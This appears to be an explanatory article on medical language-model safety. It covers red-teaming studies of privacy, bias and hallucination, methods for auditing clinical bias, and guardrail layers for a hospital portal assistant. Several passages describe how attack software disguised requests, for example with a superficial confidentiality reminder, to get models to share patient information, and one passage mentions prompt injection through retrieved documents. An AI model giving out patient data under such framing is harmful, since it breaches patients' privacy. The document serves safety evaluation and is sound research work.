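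An explicit reminder in the system prompt to follow HIPAA and the GDPR lowered the failure rate from 86% to 67%. The attacking software then disguised the requests that the models had handled safely, skipping five models whose failure rates were still above 90%. The most effective disguise was a superficial confidentiality reminder inside the request itself, which turned 49% of the safe replies into failures. Pan and colleagues suggest that such a reminder makes the model treat privacy as already dealt with. With all four disguises combined, the average failure rate rose to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate at 73%.

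For a hospital, the 86% and 67% are more useful than the 91%, because busy staff can cause those failures without trying to deceive anyone. The 81 requests mostly test whether a model will help someone share information improperly. They do not measure how easily a stranger could get another patient's record from the portal, which also depends on which records the software lets the assistant open. The drop from 86% to 67% shows that a line in the system prompt is not enough to prevent privacy breaches.

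### A bias figure that mostly measures suggestibility

For the bias test, each model answered 415 multiple-choice questions about matters such as urgency, risk and treatment. Software then changed one aspect of each question, but not the patient's condition. To reduce random variation, the researchers asked each version five times and compared the most common answers. On average, at least one of four kinds of change altered the answer to 87% of the questions.

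The combined figure of 87% depends heavily on one kind of change. Adding a sentence that encouraged a reasoning error, for example by citing a senior doctor's opinion or a recent memorable case, changed 81% of answers. Changing the patient's identity altered 24%, as did changing the patient's emotional tone or their language and dialect. A model that adopts a senior doctor's mistaken opinion endangers patients, but it could endanger all of them equally, so the 87% is a poor measure of unequal treatment.

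Even the 24% for identity is closer to a worst case than an average. The software could choose from 16 labels, including "very low income patient" and "black unhoused patient", and picked the one it predicted would change the model's answer. Physicians had selected most of the questions from an existing bias dataset, keeping those that most readily exposed differences. Any change counted, whether the new answer was better, worse or equally defensible.

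Similar hints about colleagues and recent cases had much less effect on the exam questions. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because models may have memorized much of MedQA, and because the bias scenarios that physicians wrote for the test have no agreed right answer. If the scenarios do lack an agreed answer, some of the 81% reflects hints moving models from one reasonable option to another.

### Why hallucinations average 74%

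In the hallucination test, which involved no attack, the researchers gave the 15 models difficult medical prompts and used a detector made of several language models to check the replies. They took 131 of the prompts from the event Chang and colleagues organized, choosing ones to which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always given faulty answers.

The published average of 74% is higher than both group averages, which were 62.6% for the nine proprietary models and 72.5% for the six open ones. This is almost certainly because the 74% includes the correction for detector errors described in the previous section, while the group averages are raw figures.

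The comparisons between individual models fit this explanation. The raw rates were 80.2% for QwQ-32B and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a difference of about 30 points. The difference is 49 points in the study's statistical comparison, which is what the correction would produce.

The selection of prompts matters more than the correction. If a model failed on 74% of these 131 prompts and on none of the other 245 from the original event, its failure rate for all 376 would be 26%. We don't know how the newer models would do on the other 245, but prompts chosen because older models failed on them can't provide a typical failure rate. They can show whether known faults persist in newer models, and the 2025 models still failed on most of these prompts.

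The study also defines hallucination broadly, to include faulty reasoning, unsafe recommendations and ignored instructions as well as invented facts and citations. For example, a reply in English to a patient who speaks only Spanish would count as an ignored instruction. Unsafe recommendations were much less common than hallucinations overall. Before correction, the detector found them in about 12% of replies from models that reason step by step before answering and 14% of replies from the others.

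The choice of detector made a difference here. Pan and colleagues also built a detector on Claude, which agreed less well with the physicians' labels than the version built on OpenAI's models. Its kappa was 0.37, compared with 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For privacy and HealthBench, by contrast, judges from the two companies agreed closely.

### Eleven models and 690 scenarios

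The near-perfect scores come from John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical language models. For *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues randomly selected 690 of the 1,500 scenarios that three clinicians had prepared. Topics included medication errors, suicidal patients, ethics, privacy and billing. Some scenarios contained misleading wording, missing context, contradictory details or altered demographics. Most scenarios needed only one reply.

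GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 1 using a rubric with seven dimensions. The results were:

| Model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.964 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.956 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.936 | 0.42 |
| CALM v2 | 0.935 | 0.19 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
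| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Feier and colleagues argue that the spread of scores and the worst reply matter more than the mean, since one missed emergency can outweigh hundreds of good answers. That is a fair point about patients, but the lowest score is an unreliable way to compare models because it depends on one reply out of 690. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo ties with GPT-5 and beats Claude Opus 4.1. The number of replies below some danger threshold would be a better measure.

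Another odd result is that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished well behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. Feier and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent alignment and a weakness against certain attacks, but they include no transcripts that would rule out simpler causes, such as replies that were cut short.

Human reviewers checked 760 replies, about 10% of the total, including all the high-risk cases, all the disputed scores and a random selection of routine ones. Most of their corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had scored sympathetic replies too highly even though they left out a necessary safety step, such as sending someone with chest pain to the emergency department. The reviewers also found models changing their recommendations for no clinical reason when the patient's demographics changed, which GPT-5 sometimes missed.

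The reviewers' changes to the scores are the clearest evidence in either study of what clinicians see and software misses, but Feier and colleagues say only that reviewers changed a "substantial fraction" of the scores they checked. If the random selection of routine replies contained many errors, the roughly 6,800 replies that nobody reviewed probably contain many more. Feier and colleagues also report that changing demographic details increased errors by 10–20%, but not whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A relative increase of 20% would raise an error rate of 5% to only 6%.

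GPT-5 judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, coming second. It may have given higher scores to answers written in its own style. Rescoring a sample with a judge from another company, as Pan and colleagues did, would have helped show whether it did. The gap between GPT-5 and X-BAI is only 0.005, too small to say with confidence which did better.

Feier and colleagues do not identify the makers of X-BAI or the two CALM models in the paper or in the slides they presented in March 2026. Their employer sells competing products, so readers need to know whether it has a stake in the model that came first.

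### How GPT-4o could do so badly and so well

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which failed on 89 of 100 questions in the exam test by Pan and colleagues but received an average score of 0.948 from Feier and colleagues. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things.

The exam test kept only the questions that GPT-4o first answered correctly, then gave an attacker up to five chances to make the model fail each one. It eventually failed 89% of them. The John Snow Labs team wrote its scenarios in advance, kept the easy ones and usually asked for one reply. Its 0.948 is an average of graded scores, so a reply with a serious omission can still earn most of the points.

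Suppose a model gives 100 replies, and each meets 11 of 12 criteria. The average score is 0.92, but a test that checks only the criterion each reply missed would give a failure rate of 100%. The failure rate is the more misleading number if the replies lacked only a polite closing sentence, because the model did well. But if they left out the advice to call an ambulance, the average is more misleading because it hides a dangerous failure.

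Neither study measured how often the first reply to an ordinary message could endanger a patient, which is what the hospital would want to know about its portal assistant. The closest figure comes from the hallucination test, where 12% to 14% of replies contained unsafe recommendations without any attack or second try. But those prompts were unusually difficult, the detector made mistakes, and the models are now more than a year old.

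### Newer tests

John Snow Labs gives results for more recent models on its product page, based on 1,000 red-teaming questions. Its own Medical LLM Medium passed 95%, Claude Opus 5 passed 94%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 81%. With 1,000 questions, the one-point gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. The company says only that the questions cover 148 medical categories, and does not name the judge or define a pass.

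GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% isn't comparable with GPT-5's earlier score of 0.979, because the 83% is the share of questions passed and the 0.979 is an average that includes partial credit. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become less safe. On a separate race-bias test on the same page, the company's own model, which came first in red teaming, scored 82, below the three outside models, which scored between 91 and 95.

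Race was a weak point in an independent study too. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports on MedGuard, a test that researchers published in *Communications Medicine*. Its 1,000 expert-checked questions cover fairness, privacy, truthfulness, resistance to manipulation and the ability to cope with problems such as misspellings. The researchers tested 16 proprietary, open and medical models, whose versions the news report does not list. The models did consistently better on ordinary medical knowledge questions than on these safety questions.

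Five medical professionals also answered 200 of the questions, and on average they did better than the four models chosen for comparison, especially on fairness and resistance to manipulation. Telling the models to behave safely brought only small and inconsistent improvements, much like the privacy reminder in the test by Pan and colleagues.

The models scored lowest on equal treatment by race. The researchers wrote matching patient cases that differed only in sex, race or ethnicity, then asked the models to predict the risk of death in 50 questions and the cost of care in another 50. They counted a model as fair on a case only if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

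This is a strict standard. If a case had four alternative versions, each with an independent 80% chance of leaving the prediction unchanged, all four would match only 41% of the time. UVA Research News does not say how many versions were used or how much a prediction had to change to count as different. Some estimates of the risk of death rose and others fell, so the 0.11 shows that the predictions were unstable but not which patients would have received worse care.

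## How is a language model audited for bias in health care?

The unstable predictions in the MedGuard test may or may not have been biased. A bias audit has to distinguish bias from chance, identify which patients are disadvantaged, and determine whether any of the differences are medically justified.

### From a decision to a set of pairs

The auditor starts by choosing one decision that affects patients, such as how soon the portal assistant recommends seeing a doctor. Triage levels, tests, referrals and painkillers are common choices because software can easily compare the answers. Tone is harder to compare. Replies might express doubt about one patient's pain and sympathy for another's while giving both the same advice, so people have to read them or write a rubric for a judge model.

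The patient groups compared in an audit depend on whom the hospital serves. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of the Chinese models Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie, covered sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. It found differences by education less often than differences by the other characteristics, and the pattern changed with the task. Qwen, for example, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and rated women's need for pain medication lower. Finding no bias in one decision therefore doesn't show that a model is unbiased in another.

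The auditor then writes or collects vignettes, which are short patient stories. These should include borderline cases, because if a model sends everyone with crushing chest pain to the emergency department, that case can't reveal racial bias in the decision. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented cases ten times each and recorded six decisions per case. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model made the same choice all ten times. Nearly all the decisions that a demographic label could change may be among the other 21.

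The auditor turns each vignette into a counterfactual pair. Pairing "a Black woman" with "a white woman" is better than pairing it with "a woman", because both versions then contain the same amount of information. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a different design, in which only one version has an extra phrase about the patient's circumstances. The model's answer could then change just because a phrase was added, so the auditor would need to add an irrelevant phrase as a control. If names signal identity, the auditor needs several for each group, since a single name may have associations of its own.

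Finally, the auditor sends every version several times, in random order and with the same settings as the live assistant, and compares the answers.

### Four ways to measure a difference

Suppose an auditor tests two versions of each of 100 vignettes, and the assistant refers 40 patients to a specialist in one version and 30 in the other. The difference in rates is 10 percentage points, and the impact ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule. But if the auditor counts the patients who were not referred, the ratio is 60/70, or 0.86, and the assistant passes. An audit should report both rates, not just their ratio.

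The flip rate, which counts changed answers regardless of direction, could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. If the 30 patients are all among the 40, only 10 answers changed, but if the two sets don't overlap, 70 did.

The direction in which a model's answers change can matter more than how often they change. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency records from a Boston hospital that differed in the patient's gender and first name. They asked five models for a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Nemotron-3-Super changed its answer in 43.8% of pairs, more than any other model, but almost equally often in each direction. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer in only 11.7% of pairs but gave the less urgent level to the woman 1.34 times as often as to the man. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that ratio was 2.15.

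Gaps in error rates are the most informative measure and the hardest to obtain. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in each of two groups need a referral, and the assistant refers 40 patients from each group. In the first group, 38 of the patients it refers need a referral and 2 don't. In the second, 28 need one and 12 don't. The difference in referral rates is zero and the impact ratio is 1, yet the assistant has missed 5% of the patients who needed a referral in the first group and 30% in the second.

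To calculate this, the auditor must know who needed the referral. That answer could come from an exam key, a panel of physicians or what later happened to the patients. A flip rate is easier to calculate because it doesn't require that answer, but when two replies differ, it can't show which was wrong.

### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Suppose an auditor sends 400 pairs and the recommendation changes in 24% of them, or 96 pairs. The auditor then sends an identical message twice for each of the same 400 cases, and the recommendation changes in 15%, or 60. The excess over this baseline is 9 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 3.5 to 14.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With 50 cases, the same percentages would give an interval from about −6 to 24 points, which includes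 zero, so chance could explain the excess.

The baseline varies widely by decision and by model. In the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the answers of a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about urging caution with controlled drugs, for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. A flip rate of 24% would therefore be normal for Phi-3 Mini but far above the baseline for Qwen3 4B.

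Taking the most common of several answers, as Pan and colleagues did in their bias test, removes only some of the inconsistency between runs. A majority vote over five runs removed 39% of it for the Claude model. Auditors can also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This eliminated the inconsistency in three of four models run on the researchers' own computer, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time. If the live assistant uses a higher temperature, auditors who test at zero are also testing a different system from the one patients use.

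Even with a good baseline, the flip rate is a poor detector of small effects. For a yes/no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

expected flip rate = average baseline of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose the assistant sends one group of patients with a borderline headache to the emergency department 50% of the time and another group 60% of the time. Two answers about the first group will differ 50% of the time, and two about the second will differ 48% of the time, for an average baseline of 49%. Two answers about different groups will differ 50% of the time, so the ten-point gap in care adds one point to the flip rate.

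The auditor should therefore look at which way the answers changed. McNemar's test uses only the pairs that changed and gives the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. If 60 of the 96 changed pairs went against women and 36 against men, that probability would be about 2%. The test can still miss effects that cancel out, for instance if the assistant underrates chest pain in women and depression in men.

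Repeating the identical message also fails to control for wording, since changing "man" to "woman" alters the wording as well as the patient. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. When they reworded a sentence without changing the patient, 14.1% changed.

They then rechecked an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that had reported effects of gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than rewording did. All five involved more colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. Rewording a medical story can subtly change its meaning, which would raise the baseline and hide some real effects. But the method can detect bias: in a test with short biographies, Qwen3-32B shifted slightly away from "professor" and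 towards "nurse" when the subject became a woman, though its final answer rarely changed.

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If each of ten labels has an independent 3% chance of flipping an answer at random, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, of cases. An auditor who counts every such case as bias would find it in about a quarter of cases, even if the model were fair. Similarly, at the usual 5% significance threshold, 1,000 comparisons with no real differences would produce about 50 "significant" ones, so auditors need a stricter threshold when they make many comparisons.

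### When patients should get different answers

Some differences in a model's answers for different patients are medically justified. Severe abdominal pain should usually prompt a pregnancy test in a 25-year-old woman but not in a man. A new kind of headache is more worrying at 70 than at 20, and ancestry affects the likelihood of some inherited diseases. A flip rate of zero in such cases would be a fault. Other differences have no medical basis, and *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which Anthropic's Claude wrongly used a race-based formula for lung function, which gave inaccurate results for Black patients.

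The simplest solution is to leave out cases in which the attribute being tested matters medically. Xiao and colleagues cut 1,273 exam questions to 801 by removing such cases, along with questions that had no patient or needed an image. Young and Matthews excluded 22 sex-linked records from their gender pairs. These exclusions make the test cleaner, but the auditor can no longer catch a model that exaggerates a real medical difference.

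Bellibatlu and colleagues propose deciding before the run which differences are defensible. For each case, clinicians would also set a range of acceptable actions without knowing which version of the patient they were seeing. Suppose either of two painkillers is acceptable for a broken wrist. Switching between them is not a medical error, but if Black patients consistently get the weaker one, the treatment is still unequal. Giving them no painkiller would be both unequal and a medical error.

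This approach can miss any disparities already built into the ranges, because they come from guidelines that the same health system produced. A model that undertreats everyone equally would also show no difference between groups. The work also takes clinicians' time, which is scarce. When *Instability Floors* appeared, one geriatrician had looked at four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, so the paper did not use the ranges in any of its results.

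### The audits that set the agenda

The most widely cited large audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave 1,000 emergency cases to nine language models, which Mount Sinai does not name. They repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients.

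*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes further results, in which the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. They also directed patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than they did the reference group. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

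Omar and colleagues tested for random variation by running 100 cases five times, and found no significant difference between repetitions. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that overall rates can stay stable while many individual answers flip in both directions. This objection would be serious for flip rates, but the main results are differences in rates, for which a stable overall rate is a reasonable baseline. Random flips also would not produce a sixfold difference over so many answers.

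A difference between groups doesn't show who was harmed unless auditors know the correct answer for each case. The low-income patients may have received too little testing, the high-income patients too much, or both. An unnecessary mental health referral can stigmatize a patient and delay the right diagnosis, while an extra scan for a wealthy patient may be wasteful.

AMQA, since renamed FairMedQA, has correct answers because its cases come from exam questions. Xiao and colleagues removed the patient's race, sex and income from the 801 questions and then wrote six versions of each: white and Black, male and female, high-income and low-income. This gave 4,806 variants. The differences in accuracy for the least and most biased of the five models were:

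| Comparison | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Qwen-Max (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 14.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Male minus female | 10.9 points | 28.1 points |
| High income minus low income | 13.2 points | 24.7 points |

Chance can't explain gaps like these, because random differences between paired answers would favor each patient about equally often. GPT-4.1 answered correctly for only the white patient in 16.2% of race pairs. Given the 14.9-point gap, it answered correctly for only the Black patient in about 1.3%.

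However, the variants changed more than a demographic label. In one example, a question about a cancer patient with ringing in his ears became a story about a white man from an affluent suburb, treated at a nationally recognized cancer center by a dedicated team. Software wrote these descriptions to provoke bias and tested them on GPT-4o mini. If a description didn't change the model's answer, the software could revise it up to twice. Four reviewers, two with medical training, then checked that the clinical facts still led to the same answer.

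GPT-4o's accuracy gap between white and Black patients was 4.2 points on an older dataset that changed only the attribute, and 18.7 on AMQA, which also added descriptions. The gap between men and women was 1.5 points on the older dataset and 14.1 on AMQA. The datasets use different questions, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the added descriptions. AMQA is best understood as a stress test. It shows that a loaded social history can lead a model to answer medical questions wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often a plain race label will do so. A later round with twelve models found gaps of 3 to 19 points.

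EquityMedQA, a collection of datasets from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), tests for bias that counterfactual pairs can miss. One of its datasets contains 182 open-ended questions on topics such as heart disease, diabetes and maternal health. Many contain misinformation or an offensive premise, and some are deliberately misspelled or incomplete. If a user asks why one race feels less pain, the model may offer an explanation as if the premise were true. It might do so for every user, so the flip rate would be zero.

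Human experts have to judge these answers, which Xiao and colleagues argue makes it hard to test at scale. They report bias in 12.6% of responses on EquityMedQA. Like the failure rates in the red-teaming studies, this figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary conversations.

### What audits of newer models add

The largest recent pain audit found no statistically significant bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026), the EQUITRIAGE researchers, tested 17 models in November 2026, some with several settings. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released the month before. The researchers used six acute-pain vignettes of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an older dataset, Q-Pain. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each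 of four races, identified by either a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with the white man was significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole set.

The result is stronger for pain ratings than for drugs. A nonsignificant difference can mean that a test was too small, so Young and Matthews also checked whether they could rule out large differences. Every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, and 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point. For strong opioids, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in their first set of tests. No clinician had reviewed the six cases they wrote themselves.

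Treatment varied far more between models than between patient groups. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patients were given the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Q-Pain's clinical expert had recommended the low dose in all 50 cases. A hospital could therefore choose a model that passes a bias audit but recommends too high a dose for nearly every patient.

The pain audit's null result doesn't contradict the gender differences in EQUITRIAGE, because the two audits covered different decisions and mostly different models, and the triage audit had thousands of cases while the pain audit had 56. Chance explains little of Gemini 3 Flash's 11.7% flip rate in the triage audit, since the model changed its answer for only 0.4% of identical records. A hospital choosing between these models would have to test them on the decision it plans to use them for, with its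 own settings.

### What software can automate

LangTest is an open-source library that automates the mechanical part of an audit. David Talby of Pacific AI describes it in his slides, *Securing Clinical Trust* (Talby, 2025). The user supplies a "seed" set of questions and, for a basic run, writes three lines of code. The library then generates thousands of altered versions of the questions in more than 50 test categories, runs them on the model and produces a report.

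That makes it practical to repeat an audit whenever a vendor updates its model. Auditors still have to determine which questions resemble the hospital's own, whether a patient's sex should change an answer, and how often the answer would change even if the patient's sex stayed the same. An example scorecard in the slides gives 97.5% for demographic bias. If that means 2.5% of answers changed, the changes could be due to bias, or to chance if the model gives varying answers to the same question.

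A language model can also read individual replies and flag biased ones. In *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases* (Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026), Ansari, Fanous and colleagues tested this on 1,146 replies from Chang and colleagues' red-teaming event. Medical reviewers had found bias in 72 of them. The auditing models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old.

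Biased replies were so rare that a program that always answered "not biased" would have been right 94% of the time. The useful figures are therefore the true positive rate, which is the share of biased replies caught, and the precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are biased. When GPT-4o wrote a critique of each GPT-4 reply before judging it, it caught 58% of the biased replies, but only 23% of the replies it flagged were biased.

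The smaller o1-mini generally raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4o but missed more biased replies. When Ansari and colleagues told GPT-4o to work through the material in manageable parts and summarize as it went, it caught every biased reply, and 87% of its alarms were correct, compared with 16% to 21% with the other prompts. Such a large apparent gain from one added sentence needs confirmation on new replies before anyone relies on it.

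Even a perfect auditor of this kind would evaluate only one reply at a time. Advice to rest at home may look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares it with what another patient received. The software could help sort replies for human review, but it can't replace counterfactual pairs.

### Do labels predict bias in real records?

Most audits state the patient's identity explicitly. In real records, a name, a dialect, an insurer or a clinician's choice of words can also indicate identity, and researchers disagree about whether tests with explicit labels predict how a model will respond to these cues.

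Developers train models to handle race and sex carefully, so a model may respond more cautiously to an explicit label than to a name that implies the same group. Young and Matthews cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Tonneau and colleagues, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. The apparent bias could change in size or even direction depending on the cue. They also cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

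In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews found that changing the name and gender together made Gemini 3 Flash tend to give women less urgent levels, but changing gender alone did not. An audit that used only a gender label would have missed this tendency. For DeepSeek-V3.1, changing gender alone produced a ratio of 1.57 against women.

The best counterevidence comes from the pain audit, which was partly designed to answer this question. Young and Matthews predicted that testing with names would reveal a racial bias that testing with labels missed, but they detected none with either. They also cite Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered study of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. These results weaken the claim that explicit tests routinely miss bias in models. But both studies used tidy,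 complete cases, so they provide little evidence about the effects of dialect or the wording of clinical notes.

Labels also appear in real records. If the hospital's software pastes a patient's sex, race and insurance into the model's input, a label test checks information the model will receive in use. An assistant that receives only a name and a free-text message should be tested with names and messages written the way its patients write.

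Swapping labels or names in a vignette does not reproduce the gaps in real patients' records. A vignette gives both patients the same history, but a patient who can't afford regular visits will have fewer test results on file, and a model might treat a missing result as a normal one. Young and Matthews describe an older case in which a widely used risk algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs because it estimated need from past health costs. Race was not one of its inputs, so changing a patient's race label would not have changed its estimates.

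Hiding identity has a similar limitation. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from the triage records, Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as for identical records. This is expected because the two versions had become nearly identical. The records of real men and women would still differ in other ways after those details were removed.

A hospital needs to compare error rates among real patients to find those effects. Young and Matthews made a start by comparing the models' triage levels with later hospital admissions. DeepSeek-V3.1 had only a small calibration gap between women and men (0.013), even though it had the strongest tilt against women in the swapped pairs. But admission is an imperfect measure of correct triage, because if clinicians had admitted too few women, a model that made the same mistake would look accurate.

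## How do medical guardrails work?

A guardrail has to check each answer within a few seconds, while a bias audit can take its time comparing thousands. For example, a patient might write to the portal assistant: "This is Maria Lopez, born March 4, 1991. I'm six months pregnant and I've had a bad headache since yesterday. Can I take aspirin with my blood pressure tablets?"

Maria's message includes her name and a question about a drug, and it may describe an emergency. A bad headache in a pregnant woman with high blood pressure can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. Hospitals combine and order guardrails differently, but a fairly complete system would have nine layers, from removing Maria's name to logging the conversation.

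### Before the model answers

The first layer removes details that identify the patient. *Medguard*, a small open-source package that wraps safety checks around a language model, does this with fixed patterns by default. These patterns reliably find phone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers written in the usual way, but names have no predictable form. The default setting looks for labeled names, such as one that follows the word "patient", and would probably miss "it's Maria again". Users can switch to Presidio, a Microsoft tool that adds a trained language model and finds more identifiers. However, a trained detector might mistake "Crohn" in "Crohn's disease" for a patient's surname, or delete the date on which someone's bleeding began.

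Stored conversations need the same treatment. ZenML's *Building Guardrails for Member-Facing Healthcare AI* (2026) summarizes a talk by Rashi Agarwal, who leads AI at Hinge Health, a digital physical therapy company. Hinge removes protected health information before conversations reach its central data store, so developers don't see it in their dashboards. It also keeps its test systems entirely separate from its live system. If the detector misses a name, though, the name remains in a data store that everyone assumes contains no protected information.

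Next, the software decides whether the message belongs in the chat and whether it can wait. Some systems combine learned and fixed parts to do this. Gangavarapu explains that NeMo Guardrails, an open toolkit from NVIDIA, turns a message into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the most similar stored examples. It then uses those examples to guide the conversation along paths that developers have written. Maria's message resembles an ordinary question about combining two drugs, so this method could overlook the headache. A list of emergency words could overlook it too, because neither "headache" nor "pregnant" is alarming alone, and a rule would have to look for both together with the blood pressure tablets.

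The system prompt's rules come next. The model usually follows them, but nothing forces it to. A patient's messages can lead it to break a rule, and so can text phrased as an instruction in a retrieved document, an attack known as prompt injection. Rules can also fail without an attack, as Pan and colleagues found with their privacy reminder.

People approve the sources for retrieval, and search software picks the passages. Gangavarapu's design uses the US Food and Drug Administration's drug database and PubMed, an index of medical papers. PubMed includes outdated and contradictory studies, so approving it as a source does not make every search result reliable. In Maria's case, the search might return a general warning about aspirin in pregnancy and miss the guidelines on pre-eclampsia, and a grounding check would then pass an incomplete answer.

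Fixed rules suit doses and drug interactions because reference works already list them. *Medguard* standardizes drug names and searches FDA labels for interactions and reasons not to take a drug. It also has a built-in table of the most dangerous drug pairs. But Maria didn't name her tablets, so the software must find them in her record before it can check them against aspirin.

*Medguard* checks for drug interactions before the model writes anything, so if a patient asks what to take for a headache and the model suggests ibuprofen, that check doesn't cover the ibuprofen. If the FDA's database responds too slowly, the package lets the message through, which programmers call failing open. This keeps the chat running during an outage, but a patient whose drugs aren't in the built-in table gets an unchecked answer that looks like a checked one. For this layer, a hospital would do better to fail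 closed, by holding the answer or sending the question to a pharmacist.

### From the draft to the patient

Once the model has drafted a reply, software scores it. *Medguard* checks for invented drug names, impossible doses and overconfident claims, and inserts warnings beside them. Other systems use a judge model, which can reject good replies and pass bad ones. In an example from Agarwal, summarized by ZenML, the assistant gives the standard caffeine limit of 400 mg a day for most adults and adds that the limit is lower in pregnancy. The judge labels this reply a hallucination because the assistant never checked whether the user was pregnant. In that case, the team should fix the judge rather than the assistant.

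The guardrail usually releases, rewrites or blocks the draft depending on how its scores compare with fixed thresholds. Because the scores are inexact, a dangerous draft can get a low risk score and still be released. A rewrite can remove useful advice along with the fault, and a block leaves the patient without an answer.

Some messages should go to a person. The system can select them with a fixed rule or with a classifier that estimates urgency. Handing over Maria's message means putting it in front of a nurse. Telling her to call her midwife doesn't count, because nobody at the hospital would know that she needs help. The hand-over fails if nobody is watching the queue at 2 a.m.

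The last layer, logging, selects conversations for people to read. According to ZenML, Hinge's automated judges score live conversations on 30 to 40 or more dimensions, and users can rate individual messages. Staff read a random sample of ordinary conversations and every high-stakes one. When they find a new kind of failure, they build a new judge to detect it. Agarwal thinks the main bottleneck is the number of people available to read the results and act on them.

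Hinge ranks faults by their worst plausible outcome, so a bug that could seriously harm 0.1% of users outranks one that mildly annoys everyone. But under another of its rules, a behavior that has been live for weeks without complaints or concern from managers can't delay the launch of a new feature. This rule is risky for rare medical errors, because patients may not realize the advice they received was wrong.

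### Why some rules belong in ordinary code

At Hinge, ordinary code runs before the model on every message and makes the irreversible decisions. In ZenML's examples, the code directs users who mention self-harm or a medical emergency to 911 or to 988, the US crisis line, without passing the message to the model. It also keeps clinical questions away from the technical support assistant and verifies the user's identity before anything accesses their data.

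Emergency rules are more reliable in code than in a model's instructions because a model's behavior is probabilistic. A model that follows an emergency instruction 99.9% of the time will still fail to follow it in about 1 in 1,000 emergencies, and nobody can predict which ones. Code does the same thing whenever its condition is met, regardless of what else the patient says. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a suicidal patient's message also included normal laboratory results. A rule triggered by the patient's statement about suicide would have shown the banner every time.

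But code guarantees only that the system takes the right action once it recognizes a situation, not that it recognizes the situation correctly. A rule about who may open a record can be very reliable because code can check a login exactly, but code can't determine exactly whether a message describes an emergency. A word list would catch "chest pain" but miss "there's an elephant sitting on my chest", and it might send someone who writes "no chest pain" to the emergency department. A learned classifier handles such wording better, but it reintroduces the uncertainty that the code was supposed to remove.

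ZenML doesn't explain how Hinge's code recognizes an emergency, and it criticizes the talk for offering little guidance on which decisions need fixed rules. A hospital could use both a word list and a classifier and let either one trigger the fixed response. Together they would miss fewer emergencies than either would alone, but raise more false alarms.

### CareGuardAI, step by step

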